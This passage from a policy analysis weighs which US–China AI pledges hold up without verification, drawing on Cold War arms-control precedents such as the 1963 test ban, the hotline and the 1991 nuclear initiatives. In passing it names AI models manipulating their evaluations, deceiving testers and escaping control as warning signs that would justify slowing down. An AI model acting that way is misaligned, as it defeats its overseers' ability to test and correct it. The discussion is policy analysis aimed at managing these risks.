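Barack Obama made the largest bargain of this kind when he promised to renew the nuclear force. His plan included about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. Its resolution also included a requirement that the earlier safeguards lacked. If Congress provided less money than the plan required, the president had to explain within 60 days how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty still served the national interest.

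The money soon fell short. Congress agreed to tight spending limits in 2011, and in February 2012 Obama proposed delaying a new plutonium building at Los Alamos by at least five years. Republicans who had voted for the treaty felt cheated, though their own party had pushed hard for the limits. The tripwire gave them grounds to complain but did not get the building built. The larger programme of new missiles, submarines and bombers was still under way when the treaty expired in February 2026.

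### What the safeguards cost

Supporters of disarmament have long complained that safeguards win approval for a treaty by undermining its purpose, and they have good evidence. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, said in 1971 that without underground tests, the multiple-warhead Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective. Burr and Montford conclude that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine.

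The treaty was also meant to reduce fallout, which was the public's main fear. An American government study tentatively concluded in 2001 that exposure to fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. The safeguards didn't undo the reduction in fallout, since the superpowers' tests stayed underground, but they did defeat the hope that a test ban would slow the arms race.

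Without the safeguards, the Joint Chiefs would probably have opposed the treaty and the Senate would have rejected it. The last senator whose vote is needed can demand major concessions, and the Congressional Research Service warned that a package strong enough to win that vote might drive away the treaty's supporters. The 1963 bargain seems worthwhile compared with no treaty, but much less impressive compared with the complete ban Kennedy had wanted.

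### Six counterparts for AI

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly attached safeguards to an AI pledge. Some of the measures exist anyway, for other reasons.

| Measure | United States, late 2026 | China, late 2026 | Could it look like preparation to defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on the rival's AI | Yes, partly public | Almost certainly, but secret | Somewhat |
| Safety and defensive research | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it involves hacking or weapons |
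| Security of model weights | Uneven | Uneven, and many weights are public | Somewhat |
| Capacity to resume suspended work | No plan, as nothing is suspended | No known plan, for the same reason | Very much |
| Review date | No | No | Hardly |
| Exit clause | No | No | Hardly, if it requires notice |

Intelligence gathering is probably the best investment. In the earlier example of a secretly broken pause, the cheat gained 7.5 months of progress. Cutting the detection time from twelve months to six would reduce that gain to 4.5 months, while cutting the restart time from three months to one would reduce it only to 6.5. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The government could add a deadline, such as testing every major Chinese open-weight model within a month of its release. China's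 intelligence effort is secret, but Beijing is almost certainly making one. Each side expects the other to spy, but more spying could cause alarm because a saboteur would need the same detailed map of data centres.

*Safety and defensive research* would give skilled people in AI a reason to stay, as the weapons laboratories did for those in nuclear arms. Washington's plan calls for research into understanding and controlling AI systems. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening the monitoring of AI's risks, and Chinese state-backed institutes already test models for dangerous abilities. However, to find out how well a model can hack, researchers have to help it hack as well as possible. The Biological Weapons Convention left the same opening for cheating when it allowed protective work without setting a limit.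 Publishing the results without the dangerous details would make it easier to believe that the research is defensive.

The security of model weights would matter more during a pause than it does now, because a side that was cheating could steal the honest side's best model and start its secret work from there. California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but no federal law sets a general standard for private companies. In China, press reports in 2025 said that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets. Security can't protect models that Chinese companies have already published. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival might see a heavily fortified data centre as a sign that its owner intends to race. Ordinary security would reveal little about intent, because companies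 also have to keep out criminals.

Maintaining the capacity to resume suspended work would be cheaper for AI than it was for nuclear tests. The Pacific test base had little other use, but AI companies could use their chips to serve customers with existing models. Keeping the research teams together would be harder. Rehearsing would also be harder, because a drill that loaded a training run onto thousands of chips would look like a breach to outsiders. A country could announce the drill in advance, though its rival might not believe the announcement.

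The accusations over nuclear test sites show that staying ready can look suspicious. For the Shenzhen pledge on military AI, the equivalent would be a fully autonomous weapon system that an army had tested and kept in reserve. A rival could not easily tell whether the army had switched it on.

None of the AI pledges has a review date. The presidents meet often, but they can spend a summit on tariffs without asking whether either side has kept its word. A scheduled review every six or twelve months would require them to ask. American officials considered a similar arrangement in 1978, when they discussed a nuclear test ban lasting only three or five years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought three years less risky, provided that testing resumed afterwards. But they also doubted that a short ban with an announced option to resume would persuade other countries to give up nuclear weapons. At each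 AI review, the two governments should therefore decide whether to continue the pledges, without treating a return to unrestricted work as the normal result.

States need no *exit clause* to leave a non-binding pledge, but the AI pledges include no promise to give notice before leaving. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty required 90 days' notice, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff still feared that the Soviet Union would leave suddenly and conduct a large series of tests. Notice also doesn't protect against a state that stays in a pledge and secretly breaks it.

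A government also has to decide when evidence of cheating is strong enough to justify leaving an agreement. An American official wrote in the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, a 1963 paper for the defence secretary, that except after a flagrant violation "a degree of ambiguity probably will always exist". Clinton's sixth safeguard suggests a partial answer, since the version the Senate adopted would have required officials to certify every year that the weapons were sound. For AI, intelligence chiefs could report every year on whether they still believed China was keeping its pledges. If they did not, the president could be required to explain to Congress why he was staying in the agreement. That would make it harder for officials to keep quiet about a breach, but Beijing might see the annual report as a planned accusation.

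Congress could put such requirements into the annual defence law, as it did in 2024 with its statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The requirements would then survive a change of president, and Congress could name one official to run them, which would address Hosmer's complaint. China's leaders could order the same measures without a public debate. But American politics is more open, so Chinese officials would see the United States preparing for the pledge to fail, while American officials would have to guess what China was preparing.

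## Which AI pledges stay safe without verification?

A pledge is safe without verification if the government that keeps it loses little when the other secretly breaks it. Either government can judge a proposed pledge by asking four questions:

1. *Own interest:* would we want to do this even if the rival did not?
2. *Cost of a breach:* if the rival cheats, are we worse off than with no pledge at all?
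3. *Warning:* would a breach show itself in time for us to respond?
4. *Defences:* does the pledge tempt us to drop a defence we would otherwise keep?

Some of the questions matter more than others. A *self-enforcing pledge* commits both governments to something they would want to do anyway, so each has reason to keep it whatever the other does. A breach of such a pledge usually does the honest side little harm, because that side would have behaved the same way without the pledge. Warning matters mainly when a breach would do significant harm. The answer on defences depends partly on what a government does after pledging, so hedging safeguards can turn a fail into a pass.

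### Three arrangements without inspectors

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to install the first hotline, a direct teleprinter link. Neither side promised to tell the truth on it. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the fighting.

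The hotline did not stop leaders from lying. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops. Those troops had just killed the Afghan leader. But the false answer left Carter no worse off than he would have been without the hotline.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with dangerous behaviour by American and Soviet warships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with two Soviet warships in two days. The legally binding agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. It had no inspectors, but the crew of the other ship could see a breach as it happened, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy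 secretary, said in the 1980s that incidents were far rarer than before the agreement.

In 1988 Soviet warships still deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters Moscow claimed as its own. The agreement covered the high seas and could not settle whose waters they were.

The United States and China adopted similar but non-binding rules for encounters at sea in 2014, and later added rules for aircraft. These have worked less well than the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of an American one, and in 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions of its aircraft in two years. One likely reason is that Beijing doesn't want American patrols near its coast at all, so it doesn't want to make them safe. Chinese officials have reportedly compared such rules to giving a speeding driver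 a seat belt. The 1972 agreement served both sides' interests because the Soviet navy also sailed far from home and wanted the same protection as the American navy.

The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 were the most ambitious of the three arrangements. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons within a few years, without a treaty or inspections.

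From 2004, American officials said that Russia had not done everything it promised, and nobody could check. Russia now has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range nuclear warheads by outside estimates, and the United States has about 200. But Bush had wanted to give up most of the American weapons anyway, because the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe and many of them could only have exploded on German soil. He also wanted Soviet warheads gathered in safer places before the Soviet Union broke up. Russia's reported failure to finish left an imbalance, but without the initiatives the United States would have faced far more Russian warheads.

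### Sorting the AI pledges

| Pledge | Own interest | Cost of a breach | Warning | Defences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Safe: silence leaves us where we were |
| Warnings about criminals and terrorists | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Safe: a withheld warning costs no more than having no pledge |
| Human control of nuclear use | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Safe: each side has its own reasons to keep it |
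| Testing before release | Pass | Pass | Partly | Pass | Safe: tests cost little and help the tester |
| Exchange of testing methods | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Safe in small steps: nobody can take back what they have shared |
| No attacks on critical infrastructure | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Safe only if each side keeps up its defences |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Partly | Fail | Fail | Fail | Unsafe unless narrowed: restraint could lose a battle |
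| Limits on training compute | Fail | Fail | Partly | Partly | Unsafe: the honest side falls behind |
| Mutual pause | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Unsafe: the honest side falls behind fastest |

**The incident channel** fails only the warning test, because Washington cannot tell whether Beijing's silence means that nothing has happened, that Chinese officials know nothing, or that they are hiding something. Starting the channel with incidents in which an AI system breaks into the other country's computers would help here too, because the victim may find traces in its own records. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests much the same trigger in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and adds that the two governments would need technical staff to run the channel.

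The channel could help most in the first hours after such an intrusion. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that rogue agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. Because such an assurance could be a lie, a government should check any message it receives and keep its defenders at work while it does so.

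**Pledges to share tips about criminals and terrorists** also fail only on warning, since neither country can tell when the other has withheld a tip. The United States already gives such tips to adversaries. In March 2024 it told Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. An engineered virus could spread between the United States and China, so both have a reason to stop people who might make one.

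The difficulty is deciding who counts as a terrorist. Beijing has used the word for Uyghur activists abroad, and a pledge to share names could help it pursue them. The two governments could avoid this by exchanging information about methods and planned attacks instead of names.

Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate twelve possible topics for a US–China dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Risks from non-state groups ranked near the top when he combined feasibility with importance. The sample is tiny and comes from his own contacts, but the former officials had taken part in earlier talks and seen many of them fail.

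The pledge to keep **human control of nuclear use** also gives neither government warning if the other cheats, and there is no good fix because neither will show the other how its launch system works. But the pledge hardly needs a fix, because each government wants to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and the pledge doesn't reduce its ability to retaliate.

**Testing before release** comes closest to meeting every condition. By the earlier estimate, an honest country would lose only about a month of progress even if the other cheated for more than a year. Outsiders can also test many models after release, and may notice if a developer skipped its own tests. An honest country would lose too much progress if the pledge obliged it to hold back any model that did badly. Each government could instead promise only to test, and then decide for itself what to do with the results.

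The United States might break this pledge through disorder. Its review of new models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the Office of Senator Mark R. Warner complains of unpredictable decisions and opaque standards in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). China's review is compulsory, but much of it concerns political content. A pledge that named the dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons, would give both countries something definite to do.

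**The exchange of testing methods** is not quite safe without verification, because a side that shares its methods can't take them back if the other attends the talks, takes notes and offers nothing. A good test of whether a model can hack also gives its developers something to aim for. The two sides could keep the most dangerous test questions to themselves and trade general methods a few at a time, so that each sees what the other has brought before sharing more. Even a one-sided exchange might help the United States, because people around the world download Chinese models and American networks are safer if those models are harder to misuse.

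A pledge of **no attacks on critical infrastructure** is safe without verification unless it leads a country to relax its defences. In 2015 both countries accepted a United Nations report saying that states should not deliberately damage each other's critical infrastructure with cyberattacks. A blackout is easy to notice, though finding out who caused it can take much longer. Preparations for an attack are far harder to see. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, which Beijing denied.

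The main danger is that power and water companies might treat a pledge against AI attacks as a reason to spend less on security. Each government can guard against this by continuing to search its own networks, which it can do without anyone's consent. Extending the pledge to ban hidden access as well as attacks would probably fail, because both armed forces probably want such access in case of war.

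A pledge of **human involvement in major military actions** has several problems. Most commanders want people to decide whether to start a war, but they may want a machine to respond to missiles that arrive in seconds. A breach might stay hidden until the fighting began, and an army that took the pledge seriously might put off building automatic defences. A narrower pledge could avoid most of these problems by requiring a human to order the start of any attack but letting ships and bases shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

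The pledge has not visibly slowed the Pentagon's AI plans. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. That was seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, and no one has announced any change to the plans.

Neither government has its own reason to keep **limits on training compute**, the computing power used to train a model, because neither wants to restrict its companies alone. A high limit would give somewhat better warning of cheating than a low one, since satellites might reveal a very large hidden site. A country might also stop building the data centres it would need if the limit collapsed. The number chosen could also favour one side. James Lewis of CEPA says that in past talks on conventional arms, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American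 weapons but not its own. A compute limit just above what Chinese companies could afford to use would similarly restrict only American ones, while an early freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American lead.

**A mutual pause** fails every test for a government that mainly fears losing the race. It would do better with a government that expected its own next model to escape, because that government would want to stop even if its rival continued. Neither the American nor the Chinese government behaves as though it expects this. Only verification would fix the problem for a long pause or a tight limit on compute.

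### Four views of how far to go

The R Street Institute supports talks but not signed agreements, which is sensible for compute limits and pauses. But it also accepts consensus on AI in military systems as an aim of those talks, and that could hurt an army that keeps its word more than a binding duty to test models would hurt a company that does the same.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) proposes an even more modest arrangement, in which technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they find and reduce the risks of hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cripple infrastructure. Neither side would do anything in exchange for a concession. The talks would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models, and Washington would not use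 them to press China to stop publishing its models.

Their model is the Lima pledge of 2024. They argue that Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each had decided for his own reasons to keep humans in control. That nearly fits the definition of a self-enforcing pledge. The weakness of this approach is that promising what both sides already do changes little. The exchange could still help them do it better, and it would give them practice in talking, which they lacked in Geneva in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

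Others would go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo suggests red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite both men, think these ideas are too ambitious for the first rounds.

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on when to slow down. Her early warning signs include AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing power use.

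Owners have more reason of their own to stop at some of these signs than at others. If a model deceives its testers, its owner has reason to stop and fix it whatever the rival does. But AI that speeds up research is what the owner wants, and stopping would mean giving up an advantage just as it arrived. A pledge to stop at signs of deception could therefore work with little checking, while one to stop when AI speeds up research would need the serious risk of being caught that Wagman wants for the whole scheme.

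Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, wrote to Trump in September asking for a verified agreement. According to IANS, they want a formal text covering how both countries develop, test and use advanced models, and they ask Trump to consider a mutual pause. The senators are right that the most demanding items on their list need verification. But the methods for checking a pause are not ready, and a single package could delay the pledges that don't need verification. The senators partly allow for this by saying that domestic safeguards should not wait for Beijing.

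The four views conflict less than they seem to. Washington could begin with the Brookings exchange, add Wagman's brakes where a company would want to stop anyway, and meanwhile work on the verification the senators want. R Street would object once an American company had to give something up.

### Does Beijing's fear of losing control help?

On 13 September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article that complained about technology controls and, according to the Los Angeles Times, also warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. The newspaper quoted an American official who thought the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. If Beijing is that worried, it might keep some pledges out of self-interest.

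But Chen's article was mostly about people using AI against China. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* puts "hostile forces" who spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" at the top of his concerns. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists foreign spies, malicious software and Chinese users who feed sensitive data into foreign AI products. Chen also wrote that algorithms increasingly determine how accurate military strikes are, which is more likely to make a government build such weapons than give them up. In the translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

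There is better evidence that China fears AI itself might escape control, which is a marked change from Geneva. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that Xi mentioned the risk in a prominent speech in July and that it has been appearing more often in official documents. He also said that China was watching incidents such as the Hugging Face attack very closely.

This fear gives Beijing its own reasons to test models, keep them out of nuclear launch decisions and keep its companies' agents under control. It gives Beijing much less reason to keep pledges that require telling Washington anything. When SARS broke out in 2002, Beijing had good reason to contain it, but officials concealed the scale of the outbreak for months. An AI accident could embarrass the party in the same way, so the incident channel is only partly self-enforcing.

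The fear does not make a pause self-enforcing either, because China would still be exposed to a runaway American system if it stopped alone. It could reduce that danger only through a bargain, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that China thinks the problem needs a negotiated solution, particularly when it believes it is behind. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals for limits as a trap.

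The American commitment is no more certain than the Chinese one. Trump called the growing worries about AI a "hoax" in September, two months before he promised joint guardrails. A pledge is self-enforcing only if both governments want what it requires, so pledges that depend on fear of runaway AI may last only as long as both leaders share that fear.

### Do harmless pledges drift into harmful ones?

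R Street's main objection to harmless pledges is that they may not stay harmless, because officials who have set up a channel want to use it and presidents want something to announce. Recent events give the objection some support. Trump announced his "joint guardrails" less than two months after the September summit and, according to Frudd, told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

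The Cold War record is mixed. The informal halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 collapsed, and its collapse led to a binding treaty in 1963. But the Incidents at Sea Agreement never grew into a limit on navies. Gorbachev pressed for naval arms control in the late 1980s, but the US Navy refused, and the two navies kept holding their yearly meetings. Arms control supporters hoped to turn the 1991 initiatives into a treaty with inspections, but nobody ever did.

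AI pledges would probably drift from safe to dangerous in small steps. Officials who exchange testing methods might agree on a common test, then on a score that counts as dangerous, then on a promise to withhold any model that reaches it, and finally on a limit on training such models. The common test is harmless. The promise to withhold a model fails the question about cost, and the limit on training fails both that question and the one about own interest. A government that asked the four questions again at each step would see where the danger began, and could accept the common test without the limit on training.

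A president who has praised an agreement may find it hard to refuse the next one. MacCarthy and Schonander would reduce this pressure by keeping any talks on regulation or export controls separate from the technical exchange. Congress could also require the administration to publish every new AI pledge with a short explanation of what the United States would lose if China secretly broke it.
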